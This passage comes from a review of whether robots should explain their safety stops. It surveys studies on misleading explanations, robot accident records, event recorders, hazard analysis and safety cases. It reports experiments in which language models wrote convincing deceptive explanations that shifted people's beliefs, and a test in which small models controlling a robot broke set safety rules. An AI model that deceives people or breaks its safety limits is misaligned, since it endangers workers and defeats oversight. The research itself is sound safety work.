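While they had help, people given wrong explanations did significantly worse than people given correct ones, by a little less than one photograph in 12. They did about as well as people given advice alone. The gap between the wrong-explanation and correct-explanation groups was larger in the later test, but the evidence for it was weaker (p = 0.085).

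Spitzer and colleagues also asked participants to describe each style and had a language model score the answers. People who had seen wrong explanations scored 55%, significantly lower than the 62% scored by those who had received advice without explanations.

A worker who hears the wrong reason for a correct stop might likewise learn a false rule about what stops the robot, and act on it later when circumstances have changed.

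### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

In *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024), Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues asked 162 participants to judge eight cases from data on stroke risk, rainfall or the safety of drinking water. Participants gave their own answer, saw the answer of a supposedly intelligent system, and then decided whether to change theirs. The system chose its answers at random and was right half the time. For one group, it added an explanation that software had composed to make the answer look justified.

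When a participant and the system disagreed, the odds of the participant switching to the system's answer were 2.18 times as high with an explanation as without one. The figure could plausibly be from 1.04 to 4.56, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. People who saw explanations were also more confident in their final answers and reported more trust in the system.

Participants' initial confidence mattered more than whether they received an explanation. Those who were unsure of their own answer switched 87% of the time with an explanation and 71% without one. Confident participants switched 14% of the time with an explanation and 10% without. A new worker who doesn't know why a robot has stopped is therefore more likely to accept what it says than a colleague who saw what happened.

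Most of the individual facts in these explanations were true. A typical explanation reported that 86% of people with similar characteristics had a low risk of stroke. Others gave a counterfactual, such as that the system would have predicted no rain if certain values had been different. The system had used none of this information, so even a counterfactual explanation can give an invented reason.

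Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, compared the effects of false AI verdicts with and without explanations. The 589 participants rated how true news headlines were from 1 to 5, saw feedback from an AI system, and could then change their ratings. A false verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a false verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

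GPT-3, a much older model than those now available, wrote the explanations, and the researchers selected the better ones. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were no less susceptible. Explanations whose reasoning did not support the verdict were less persuasive, so people did notice some bad arguments. A language model that receives a wrong sensor reading from a robot may write an equally coherent argument for it, even without any intent to deceive.

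### Which type of explanation people prefer

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) compared seven types of explanation with no explanation. A virtual agent, shown as a picture of a small humanoid robot, suggested answers while 286 online participants worked through multiple-choice questions about imaginary people. The agent suggested a wrong answer on five of the 14 main questions, and its explanation supported that answer. Participants then filled in a 30-item questionnaire about how clear and useful the explanations were.

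Counterfactual explanations scored highest, with 177 out of a possible 210. They described how the situation would have to change for the second most likely answer to be right. Giving no explanation scored 158. Tables of confidence scores for each answer came last with 145, significantly below every other type of explanation. These results support the decision to let workers ask "what if?" and to translate "visibility confidence 0.52" into words.

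Although people liked counterfactuals more, the type of explanation had no significant effect on how many questions they got right, how long they took or how often they accepted the agent's suggestions. With about 36 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

Silva and colleagues also told participants that a different agent was helping with each question. This prevented people from building up trust in one agent over time, which is how over-reliance on a robot at work would probably develop.

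### When explanations improve judgement

Explanations can also restore lost trust, which is useful only if the robot is trustworthy. In *When Robots Say No* (Hunt, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined to help immediately when asked. Their trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot gave a reason, but it recovered better over time if the robot had explained itself. A robot that makes a protective stop is also refusing to do what people want, and a co-worker who understands why has less reason to override it.

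The best evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance comes from five studies with a total of 731 people. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide, not necessarily consciously, whether checking an answer is worth the effort. A simple version of the argument is that a person checks when:

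p × L > c

Here p is how likely the person thinks the answer is to be wrong, L is the loss they would suffer from a mistake, and c is the effort of checking. An explanation helps if it lowers c. If checking the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people may skip both and accept the answer.

Vasconcelos and colleagues asked participants to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the route to that exit highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could spot the mistake. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

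In the first study, highlighting reduced over-reliance in the hardest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, but not in the easy mazes or the medium ones, where Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected an effect. In later studies, explanations that were easier to check and higher payments for correct answers reduced over-reliance more. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), written directions such as "left, up, right" had no benefit at any level of difficulty. A line that changed colour where it crossed a wall worked particularly well.

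These results are compatible with those of Sadeghi and colleagues, who point out that a maze can be hard to solve even though its solution is easy to check. Their own participants had no practical way of checking a prediction about rain, and the explanation gave them nothing they could test.

The maze studies also depended on wrong answers having explanations that looked wrong. A robot's explanation may or may not have this property:

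| What the robot says | What the worker would have to do to check |
|---|---|
| "A forklift is blocking my front scanner." | Glance at the scanner |
| "Something is 1.2 metres away on my left." | Look to the robot's left |
| "My visibility confidence is 0.52." | Nothing practical |
| "There is nobody behind the beam." | Walk around the beam, possibly into its path |

The last answer is the most dangerous of the four because it is the hardest to check safely, and a mistake could lead the worker to restart the robot while someone is in the way. A robot that cannot make such an answer easy to check should perhaps not give it.

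### From a screen to a steel beam

Experiments on screens can underestimate how readily people follow a robot. In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2015), Robinette, Wagner and Howard asked people to find their way through simulated mazes, where they could choose to use a robot guide. When the robot performed poorly, about half of the participants reported less trust in it. In the smoke experiment a year later, the robot's poor performance made no difference.

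*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that a feeling of real danger may increase over-reliance, possibly because people hand over responsibility to the robot. This seems to conflict with the maze studies, in which people checked more carefully when they had more to gain. But people in an emergency have less time to check, and they can't easily inspect both exits in a smoky hallway. This difficulty could outweigh the higher stakes. The experiments also differed in their participants and in whether the robot was physically present, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

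Wagner reports mixed results from physical experiments that tried to confirm his laboratory's simulations. In one comparison, however, people interpreted a robot's directional gestures about equally well in simulations, on video and in person. Online experiments may therefore be good enough to test whether workers understand a message, but not to predict whether they will act on it.

The worker beside the beam has an advantage over most of these participants because they can see part of the situation. In one of Wagner's simulations, 75% of people followed a robot that led them towards an exit, but only 45% did so if they saw a crowd running the other way. The worker has a similar reason to doubt what the robot says if it attributes its decision to a forklift that has already left, or if a colleague suddenly steps back from the beam.

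The worker, however, has much less time than people in the studies of buildings, headlines and water quality, who could think before answering. Spitzer and colleagues even made participants wait a few seconds before moving on. A worker deciding whether to cross before the beam moves may catch only the words "forklift" and "paused".

A worker also uses the same robot every day and usually sees within seconds whether its answer was right. Vasconcelos and colleagues withheld this feedback in the main part of their studies to keep participants' trust from changing. Workers who see the robot make mistakes could learn to check its answers, but the first mistake they notice might be about a person hidden from view.

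Most of the experiments with decision aids weight all wrong answers equally, although a worker who wrongly believes it is safe to cross is in far more danger than one who wrongly believes they must stay back.

### An experiment on a shared workcell

If it lasted several days, the foam-beam experiment suggested earlier could show whether explanations make people safer. Experienced workers would share a task with a real robot arm and would occasionally have to cross the beam's path. The robot would keep its ordinary safety functions active and would stop dozens of times.

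Four groups would experience the same stops. The first would see only a "Safety Stop" lamp, and the second would also hear an empty reason, such as "I have stopped for safety". The third would hear a specific reason they could check at a glance, and the fourth a specific reason they could not check. The empty reason would show whether merely hearing an explanation changes what people do, which Nayyar and colleagues could not establish.

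After a long run of correct specific reasons, the robot would occasionally give a wrong one, such as saying that it was waiting for a forklift when it was about to restart. Researchers would count unsafe entries, in which someone stepped into the beam's path just before it moved, and needless waits, in which someone stayed back although it was safe to cross. They would record movements as well as questionnaire answers, because Wagner found that people's accounts of their decisions often conflict with where they went.

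The overall effect would depend on how often the robot was wrong. Compared with the lamp, explanations would reduce unsafe entries if:

e < b ÷ (b + h)

Here e is the share of explanations that are wrong, b is the average number of unsafe entries a correct explanation prevents, and h is the average number a wrong explanation adds. Suppose correct explanations prevented 10 unsafe entries per 100 stops and wrong ones added 40. Explanations would then make people safer only if fewer than 20% of them were wrong.

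The three quantities may not be independent. If workers check less after a long run of correct answers, h will rise as the error rate e falls, so halving e might not halve the harm. The experiment should therefore run longer than a single afternoon, with the wrong answers placed late.

The experiment would also need more people than most studies with physical robots have had. If 20% of workers given only a lamp made an unsafe entry during the critical stops, researchers would need about 80 people per group for a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise to 40% in another group. Four groups would need about 320 workers. A first experiment could use about 160 workers in two groups, comparing the lamp alone with the easily checked reason.

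## What workplaces and accident records show

Evidence about actual injuries has to come from accident records. Many of the people in these records were fixing a fault or clearing whatever had stopped the robot, which is when a worker would be most likely to ask it what was wrong.

### What people were doing when robots injured them

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths, found by searching descriptions of fatal workplace accidents for words such as "robot" and "driverless". *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) analyses 369 accidents that injured robot operators in Korea. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) summarises a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents, three of them fatal.

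| Records | Cases | What people were doing |
|---|---|---|
| US deaths, 1992–2017 | 41 | Maintenance in at least 24, including at least 12 who were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting |
| Korean injuries, 2009–2019 | 369 | Maintenance in 43%, abnormal tasks while the robot was operating in 46%, installation or preparation in 11% |
| Severe Finnish accidents, 1989–2006 | 25 | Only about 20% happened while the robot was running automatically without a disturbance |

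Of the 41 US deaths, 12 (29%) happened during unjamming, sensor cleaning or troubleshooting. An explanation from the robot is most likely to have mattered in these cases, although nobody can say how many deaths it would have prevented. Layne describes the figures as minimums because some accident descriptions lack detail. Most of the 41 deaths seem to have involved traditional industrial robots, so the proportions may differ in collaborative applications.

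None of the three studies counts unexpected restarts separately. Lee and colleagues mention sudden start-ups only as one cause of collisions. The Finnish study comes closest to measuring workers' wrong beliefs, since in most of the accidents it covers, the robot moved in a way the worker did not expect. Those accidents include some in which the worker was not paying attention and was surprised by a normal movement.

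Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the Korean accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, including 148 to "access to dangerous places or parts". This category does not separate people who thought the robot was off from people who knew it was on and took the risk. An explanation might have helped the first group but would probably have done little for the second. Lee and colleagues suspect that heavy workloads, haste and tight deadlines cause much of the unsafe behaviour.

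*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 accidents in reports of severe injuries to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54, which mainly resulted in finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which mostly resulted in leg and foot fractures. Sanders and colleagues recommend guards, and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual hands and feet. These would protect people whether or not they understood what the robot was doing.

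### Three deaths after a robot stopped

An explanation from the robot might have worked differently in each of three fatal accidents. The Washington State FACE Program's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) gives preliminary findings on a death at a water-bottling plant in 2015. Strips of plastic wrap often tore off pallets and hung in front of the sensors on the plant's driverless forklifts. When this happened, the forklift stopped and sounded an alarm until somebody removed the plastic. Investigators believe that a worker reached under the raised forks to pull out a strip, in a spot the sensors did not cover. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift resumed its task and lowered the forks onto him.

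The alarm already signalled an obstacle, and workers knew that plastic was a frequent cause. As in the dirty-reflector accident, the worker needed a warning about the restart, such as "Press the emergency stop first, or my forks may come down," more than a reason for the stop. The manufacturer's manual required pressing the emergency stop, which would have kept the forklift still until someone reset it.

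The worker may have known this already. He had been at the plant for about a year, and signs on the forklift warned people not to stand under the forks. If he had removed many strips without being hurt, he might have ignored a spoken reminder too. A forklift that always needed a manual reset after stopping for an obstacle would have protected him either way.

In the second case, the workers had clear instructions but routinely ignored them. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission's *Secretary of Labor v. Joon, LLC d/b/a Ajin USA* concerns the death of a 20-year-old machine operator at a car-parts factory in Alabama in 2016. After a sensor fault stopped a machine, she entered a robot cell where two supervisors and other employees were already trying to fix the problem. None of them had put a personal lock on the gate to hold it open and keep the robots switched off. A robot started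 up and crushed her against another machine.

Managers had received emails about skipped lockouts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. In the 15 minutes before the accident, a security camera recorded operators entering cells five other times to deal with sensor faults without locking the gate. A supervisor was present each time and did not intervene. If a robot had told operators to use their locks, its instruction would have conflicted with what their supervisors allowed.

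Dust from welding regularly settled on the sensors, and workers had to go in and wipe it off by hand. An explanation could even have made matters worse, because telling workers which sensor to clean might have made a quick visit without a lock seem reasonable. Software that recorded the cause of every stop might have been more useful, because engineers could have used the records to look for a way to keep the dust off.

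The third death seems the one an explanation would most likely have prevented. According to SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*, an 18-year-old entered a robot enclosure in December 2024 to clean a sensor, and sensors at the entrance stopped the robot. A co-worker then reset the machine from the control panel without knowing he was inside.

The co-worker wrongly thought the enclosure was empty, and learning why the robot had stopped could have corrected that belief. Before accepting the reset, the control panel could have announced, "I stopped because someone came in, and I have not detected them leaving." The announcement would have had to be automatic, because someone who thinks the enclosure is empty has no reason to ask. Locking off the power would still have been safer. Lee and colleagues attribute 13 of the Korean accidents to "random operation by others", so the danger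 of someone else starting the robot is not limited to this case.

### What injury records leave out

Injury records leave out incidents in which nobody gets hurt. The five earlier entries all involved the same shortcut, but they would probably have gone unreported if not for the death in Alabama.

The records also seldom show what the injured person believed. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, examined 1,076 injury claims, each described in one to three sentences. They could not tell whether the robot had power in 32.7% of the claims, or whether it was in a cage in 54.8%. Descriptions that omit whether the robot was on are unlikely to include whether the worker thought it was. In one claim, a worker reached under a driverless vehicle for a safety switch and a wheel ran over their hand. The worker may have believed that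 the vehicle could not move, or may have been trying to make sure that it couldn't.

Suresh and colleagues classify 75.7% of the claims as collaborative, but they use the term broadly. Their examples include welding and material handling, which robots also do in fenced cells, so the figure does not show that three quarters of the injuries happened in collaborative applications as the current standards define them. The claims also include injuries that an explanation could hardly prevent, such as strains from lifting robot parts. Overexertion and similar causes accounted for 20.6% of the claims.

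The number of claims fell by 51% over the 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have contributed. However, they could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers for all the companies. The claims also don't include how many hours people spent near robots, so it is impossible to say whether an hour beside a robot became safer.

Temporary workers in factories made 98 of the claims. Suresh and colleagues note that such workers often lack safety training and are unfamiliar with the workplace, so they might benefit more than most from a robot that could explain its decisions.

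Interviews can uncover wrong beliefs before anyone gets hurt. Pro²Future's *Adaptive Explainability for Human-Robot Collaboration in Manufacturing* (2025) describes a study in which people did a simplified industrial task with a robot that sometimes paused, delivered the wrong part or moved ambiguously. Participants thought aloud and answered questions while instruments measured their heart rate and pupil size. They wanted to know the robot's status and what to do, and they preferred simple formats such as short texts and light signals. These preferences are at least as strong a case for better displays as for dialogue. A staged task also cannot show how people react after a hundred unnecessary stops in a month, or how often they bypass a safeguard to avoid another.

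Neither the injury data nor Pro²Future's study compares workplaces where robots explain their stops with workplaces where they do not.

### What a robot's event recorder should store

Accident investigators ask many of the same questions as a worker beside a stopped robot, but they have weeks to find the answers. UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* argues that the law should require every robot to carry an event recorder, like an aircraft's flight recorder, because without one it is more or less impossible to find out what a robot was doing before an accident, and why.

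In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) propose a standard format for a robot's data recorder. They call the recorder "ethical" because they think it would be irresponsible to use social robots without one, not because it makes ethical judgements. Each entry has a date and time, and can also contain sensor readings, motor commands, the motors' actual positions, camera images, sound, and a code for the robot's decision with a reason. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest, so someone has to secure the data soon after an accident.

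Nearly all the operational data in the draft are optional, including the robot's decision and the reason for it. A recorder could therefore comply with the draft and still leave investigators unable to determine why the robot moved.

Suppose the beam carrier started moving when a forklift drove away, and the beam hit a worker. Investigators would need at least the following data:

| Question | Data needed |
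|---|---|
| Did the robot move its own arm, or did something push it? | Motor commands and actual positions |
| Why did the safety controller allow the movement? | Every safety constraint, with its limit and the measured value |
| Did somebody restart the robot? | Resets, start commands and mode changes, and where each came from |
| Did the sensors detect the worker? | The original sensor data as well as the software's interpretation |
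| What did the robot tell the worker? | The question as the robot understood it, and the answer it gave |

A decision trace would include the safety constraints but not necessarily the original sensor data or the conversation. The sensor data matter because an entry such as "nobody present" could mean either that the area was empty or that the software missed someone. The draft standard has optional fields for text commands and replies, which could store the conversation. It has no specific field for safety limits, but manufacturers can add one.

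Winfield and colleagues suggest that a robot could also use the recorder to answer "Why did you just do that?" They acknowledge in a footnote that this conflicts with their principle that data should flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot affect the robot. A separate program that read a copy of the data but could not control the robot might avoid the conflict. In the EU, the manufacturer would also have to consider the Machinery Regulation's limits on the use of compulsory decision records.

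Storing conversations could discourage workers from asking questions. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield and colleagues explain that safety-critical industries usually keep accident investigations separate from disciplinary procedures so that staff will speak openly. A worker who asks "What happens if I reach in while you're paused?" may be trying to avoid an accident, but an employer could read the question as evidence that the worker intends to break the rules.

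### Staged accidents

Researchers in Bristol and Oxford tested event recorders by staging accidents and asking investigators to explain them. In July 2022, their joint project, RoboTIPS, had five volunteers and a Pepper robot act out an accident involving a care robot. Two investigators inspected the scene, questioned the witnesses and read the robot's logs. They correctly worked out the robot's role in the accident.

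*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged accident in a mock warehouse. A volunteer lifted boxes while wearing an exoskeleton, a robotic device that helps to move the wearer's arms. In the story, he scuffled with a co-worker, who fell and hurt his back. The volunteer then carried on without a supervisor, and a box fell on his face when the exoskeleton stopped responding. The organisers had deliberately cut its power, but the two investigators did not know this.

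The investigators correctly identified the power failure because every value in the log dropped to zero when the wearer fell. They could not determine whether he had pushed his co-worker earlier. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, but a fault that day had stopped the recorder from storing data from the muscle sensors.

Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of the power failure, but their own advice suggests the evidence was less clear than that. They recommend adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot has power and is working, because a row of zeros could mean that the recorder itself had failed.

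The recorder also stored data only once per second. In that time a person can walk 1.6 metres, so the log of a collision might contain one entry with the person at a safe distance and another after the impact.

The investigators had difficulty understanding the log and wanted software that could plot or replay the data. They wished they had examined the log before interviewing the witnesses, so that they could have asked better questions. But they warned that logs can be persuasive and misleading because they record only part of what happened.

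The organisers of a staged accident know its true cause, so they can check the investigators' conclusions. However, Winfield and colleagues did not ask a second team to investigate the exoskeleton accident without the log, so the exercise does not show how much the recorder helped. The lead investigator, Carl Macrae, also co-authored the 2020 paper that proposed this kind of investigation.

### Answering investigators' questions

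Software that answers questions about a robot's log could help investigators who find the raw data hard to read. Kunze, Gunes and colleagues propose such a system in *Towards Explainable and Trustworthy Collaborative Robots through Embodied Question Answering*. It stores the robot's knowledge and past events in a knowledge graph, a network of facts connected by their relationships. The software matches the things named in a question to entries in the graph and extracts the surrounding facts. A neural network processes these facts, and a language model turns the result into an answer. The system also keeps track of the conversation so investigators can ask follow-up questions.

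Kunze and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary conversation about a robot arm that has injured someone. The investigator learns that the robot was doing an assembly task alone, that somebody entered the workspace at 10:29, and that the arm encountered unusual forces at 10:34. This timeline is useful, but it does not explain why the arm could still hurt someone five minutes after the person entered. To explain that, the system would need information about which safety constraints were active and whether the robot still detected the person.

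Kunze and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the language model will reason correctly from the facts it receives. An investigator can reduce this risk by checking each answer against the log.

The paper presents a design but no test results. The staged accidents would be a good test, because researchers would already know what caused each one and could question the system about it and count how often it was right.

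## Hazard analysis and the safety case for an explanation

In a hazard analysis, engineers ask how each step of a design could go wrong and choose safeguards against the dangerous failures. They mostly use it for machinery and control software, but they can also apply it to a spoken sentence.

### Asking how a message could go wrong

HAZOP, short for "hazard and operability study", comes from the chemical industry. Analysts combine a property of the process, such as temperature or flow, with a guideword such as "no", "more", "less" or "reverse". For "flow" and "reverse", for example, they consider what would happen if a liquid ran backwards through a pipe. They then record possible causes, consequences and safeguards. Because HAZOP starts with a departure from the plan rather than a broken part, it suits speech, which can mislead someone even when all the equipment works.

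In *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, Guiochet (2016) adapted HAZOP to robots. Analysts draw each encounter between a person and a robot as a series of messages, such as pushes on a handle, button presses or spoken words. They then apply guidewords to five attributes of each message: its place in the sequence, its timing, its sender and receiver, the condition for sending it, and its content.

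Analysts tried this method on a walking aid for patients and two mobile factory robots with arms. For one of the factory robots, they derived 1,397 possible deviations from 91 messages, and 274 of those deviations led to a safety recommendation. Each of the three studies took one analyst less than half a month. For the walking aid, the analysts found every hazard that an earlier workshop had identified, plus new ones, such as the robot getting in the way of medical staff.

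The results depend on what the analysts include in their diagrams. In the factory study above, the analyst skipped the guidewords about senders and receivers because the diagrams showed only one robot and one person. A similar diagram for the beam carrier would leave out the forklift driver and everyone else within earshot. Guiochet also notes that the tables do not record surroundings such as lighting, so an analyst could easily forget background noise.

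One entry for the walking aid shows how an analysis can stop too soon. The robot wrongly concludes that its battery is low and refuses to help a patient stand up. The table lists the effect as "Patient is confused", with no severity or recommendation. But a confused patient might try to stand up alone, just as a confused worker might walk up to a halted robot.

### "You may step forward now"

Suppose the beam carrier has raised a beam into position and a worker has to bolt it in place. The designers want the robot to say "You may step forward now" once its arm has stopped. The sentence is safe to act on only if the robot stays still while the worker is there, nothing else threatens the worker, and the right person hears it.

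| Guideword | What goes wrong | Possible effect | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | The robot says nothing | The worker gets tired of waiting and walks up on a guess | A lamp showing the same information, and training that silence means "stay back" |
| Late | The worker hears the sentence when the robot is about to move again | The worker walks into the beam's path | The controller holds the robot still before the sentence starts |
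| Early | The robot speaks while its arm is still braking | The worker reaches a moving beam | The sentence plays only after the safety system confirms a standstill |
| Opposite | The robot gives permission when it should give a warning | The worker enters a dangerous area | A scanner that stops the robot, and a check of the message against the controller's state |
| More | The worker goes further than the designers intended | The worker enters the forklift's route | A stated limit, such as "up to the yellow line" |
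| Less | The robot leaves out a condition, such as "until the lamp flashes" | The worker stays too long | A fixed sentence that always includes the condition |
| Wrong person | A colleague on the far side of the beam steps forward | The colleague enters an area nobody has checked | A named or illuminated place, and sensors on every side |

The "opposite" row also affects how designers should phrase warnings. A single hammer bang could drown out the "not" in "You may not step forward now" and turn the warning into permission, which can't happen with "Stay back".

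The "late" row is harder to deal with. Suppose the software checks that the robot is still, takes 1.7 seconds to compose an answer and 1.5 seconds to speak it, and the worker takes another second to react. The check is 4.2 seconds old when the worker takes the first step. A faster computer would shorten this delay but not remove it.

A better solution is for the dialogue software to send the controller a request to hold the robot still, wait for confirmation and only then play the sentence. This gives the software some influence over the robot. The risk is small if the controller accepts requests to stay still but never requests to move, because a mistaken request would then only waste time. Someone would have to release the hold with the normal reset.

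Most of these safeguards prevent the beam from hitting the worker but do nothing about the forklift, which the robot does not control. The designers could instead change the sentence to "My arm is locked. Check for forklifts before you step forward." The robot would then report only the state of its arm, which it can monitor, and leave the worker to judge whether it is safe to step forward.

### A robot that supports patients during X-rays

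The closest precedent for analysing a robot's messages is *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a study of a two-armed prototype hospital robot called MammoBot. The robot is meant to hold patients in position for breast X-rays if they lack the upper-body strength to do so themselves. Staff cannot support them by hand because of the radiation.

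The team first mapped the procedure with radiographers, robot engineers and representatives of people with spinal injuries. They then used SHARD, a relative of HAZOP for computer systems, to examine what would happen if each step was missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value. They also used STPA, a method for finding unsafe actions by any part of a system, and concentrated on the people. They listed 35 unsafe actions by radiographers or patients, such as approving a movement before the patient was steady, and seven errors that could happen at any stage.

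Stefanakos and colleagues conclude that many hazards arise without any component failing, for example when someone acts too early or misreads what the robot is doing. They tightened all 19 of the original requirements and added eight. Several of these concern explanations. The robot must state what it is doing, which checks remain and why there is a delay. It must also make clear when a decision is provisional, and patients must confirm that they have understood critical instructions before the next step. But a nervous patient may say "yes" without having understood, so asking the patient to repeat the instruction would be a better test.

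Three entries in the tables concern the robot giving a wrong reason. If it reports the wrong type of fault, staff may overreact, underreact or recover from the fault badly. If it gives the wrong reason for an adjustment, the radiographer may make the wrong correction. The team rated both hazards as medium. They rated the third, a wrong reason for repeating an X-ray, as low, although it could lead to the same mistake again.

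The patient or radiographer can also stop MammoBot by saying "stop". The team rated a missed or delayed "stop" as a high hazard, because the robot would keep moving. They rated a falsely heard "stop" as low, because it would only interrupt the procedure. They therefore recommend several ways to stop the robot, at least one of which must be safety-rated and independent of the user interface.

These ratings do not transfer directly to a building site. The team rated ambiguous feedback from the robot as an "annoyance", the lowest level, but ambiguous feedback about a steel beam could get someone crushed. The ratings are also expert judgements about a planned procedure, and Stefanakos and colleagues have not yet tested whether the new requirements prevent errors.

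### Doubting one's own judgement

An explanation can also harm people in ways that an analysis of collisions would miss. In *EHAZOP*, Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2024) used guidewords to look for ethical hazards in Ari, a humanoid robot for people who need support at home. The seven guidewords describe differences from what the user expects: more, less, early, late, opposite, in addition and never. For example, they asked what would happen if Ari watched its user more than the user expected.

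The hazard analysis covered Ari's physical design and two of its functions: offering a video call when the user seems lonely and suggesting stretching exercises. It produced 21 entries, including loss of privacy and misplaced trust. Two of the hazards were missing from the British standard on robot ethics. In one, "erosion of confidence", Ari wrongly infers that someone is lonely, and the person begins to doubt their own feelings.

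Similarly, a worker beside the beam carrier who sees the beam slipping might hesitate to shout a warning if the robot has just said that the beam is secure. Explanations that tell people what to look at, such as "I measure a firm grip; please check the left clamp", would give the worker's own observations more weight.

The five workshop participants were the five authors, who acknowledge that this may have biased the results. Unfortunately, they also ran out of time for Ari's medication reminder, the function most like a safety message, because a late or missing reminder could physically harm a user.

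### How a safety case works

A hazard analysis lists dangers and safeguards. A safety case is the argument that those safeguards are good enough. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) describes how such arguments work. Engineers start with a main claim, such as "this installation is acceptably safe for moving beams on this site". They divide it into smaller claims until they can support each one with evidence, such as a test result. They also state their assumptions and the setting, so that critics can see where to object.

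Britain's offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. They are also common in aviation and defence. The argument in a safety case is always open to revision, because new evidence can overturn a claim that once seemed well supported.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that traditional safety cases assume a stable design, whereas an outside supplier may update a language model without the system owner's control. If a robot uses such a model to explain its decisions, tests run before an update would be weak evidence about the explanations it gives afterwards. An integrator could avoid this by keeping a fixed version of the model on the robot and repeating the tests before any update.

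In the safety case, an integrator who adds explanations to a robot can either assume that they protect no one or count them as part of the protection.

### A safety case that gives the explanation no credit

Here the integrator claims only that the installation is at least as safe with the dialogue software as without it. This requires three smaller claims:

- The software cannot start the robot, change its safety settings or slow down its safety functions.
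- The risk assessment does not count on anyone hearing or following an explanation.
- People who act on an explanation remain protected even if it is wrong.

The main advantage is that safety still depends on parts that engineers know how to test. Explanations can still help people, but the installation does not become unsafe when the speech recogniser fails or the hall is too noisy. The integrator can also improve the wording of the explanations without reassessing every safety function. If the installation uses a monitor like the one Rashid proved correct, the proofs remain valid whatever the robot says.

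Tests of language models support keeping the safety limits outside their control. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) gave four small language models control of a humanoid robot in text-only tests. The models had to follow five rules based on ISO 10218, such as stopping when a person was within half a metre. In sessions of 100 commands, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the rules rarely or never, but GPT-4o-mini broke them up to 13 times in a session.

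Shortening the conversation history reduced other problems in all three commercial models, but it raised GPT-4o-mini's violations from an average of 3.8 per session to 7.2. More capable models would probably do better, but a simple program can enforce a distance limit every time, so there is little reason to use a language model for it. Bajrami and colleagues also recommend leaving hard limits to conventional monitors.

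The third claim is the difficult one, because dialogue software that cannot influence the controller can still affect safety through the people who listen to it. Safety functions rely on assumptions about human behaviour, such as a walking speed of no more than 1.6 metres per second. In the earlier example, the robot needed a separation of 1.09 metres at that speed. If it said "Quick, come and help" and a worker ran over at 3 metres per second, the required separation would be 1.65 metres.

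An explanation can also lead people into areas the sensors do not cover. At the water-bottling plant, a truthful report of plastic under the forklift's forks would have directed the worker to the spot where the forks crushed him.

The integrator therefore has to check where people might go in response to each message, and how quickly. The robot may say "I stopped because something is blocking my scanner" if the approach to the scanner is safe. It may say "You may step forward now" only if other safeguards protect the worker from every serious hazard there, including the forklift.

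### A safety case that relies on the explanation

The other approach is to claim that explanations reduce the risk of injury. The best argument for this claim is that some risk remains after engineers have taken every practical measure, and manufacturers already use signs and training to reduce it. A robot can give more specific information than a sign, at the moment someone needs it. For example, a control-panel announcement might have prevented the death in December 2024.

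In *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning*, Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues (2025) consider appropriate trust a key part of safety and argue, more generally, that robots can earn it by communicating clearly. This is plausible, but their experiments concern how robots plan and assess risks, not whether explanations lead people to trust robots appropriately.

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, provide a template for this kind of safety case. An explanation must faithfully describe how the system works, reach the right people at the right time and place, and be in a format they can understand. They apply the template to software that diagnoses eye disease. The software first maps the tissues in the eye and then bases its diagnosis on that map. Doctors can inspect the map because making one is part of their own method.

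Ward and Habli also warn that even explanations that closely match a system's behaviour can mislead users. One decision may have several equally good explanations, for example, or a tiny change in the data may produce a different explanation. Reading the reasons from a decision trace doesn't fully solve either problem, because two constraints may fail at once and a score may hover around its limit.

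The template has no claim about how people behave after hearing an explanation. People may trust a convincing explanation too much, so a robot's safety case needs a claim that its explanations are not over-trusted, as well as claims that they are faithful, timely and understood.

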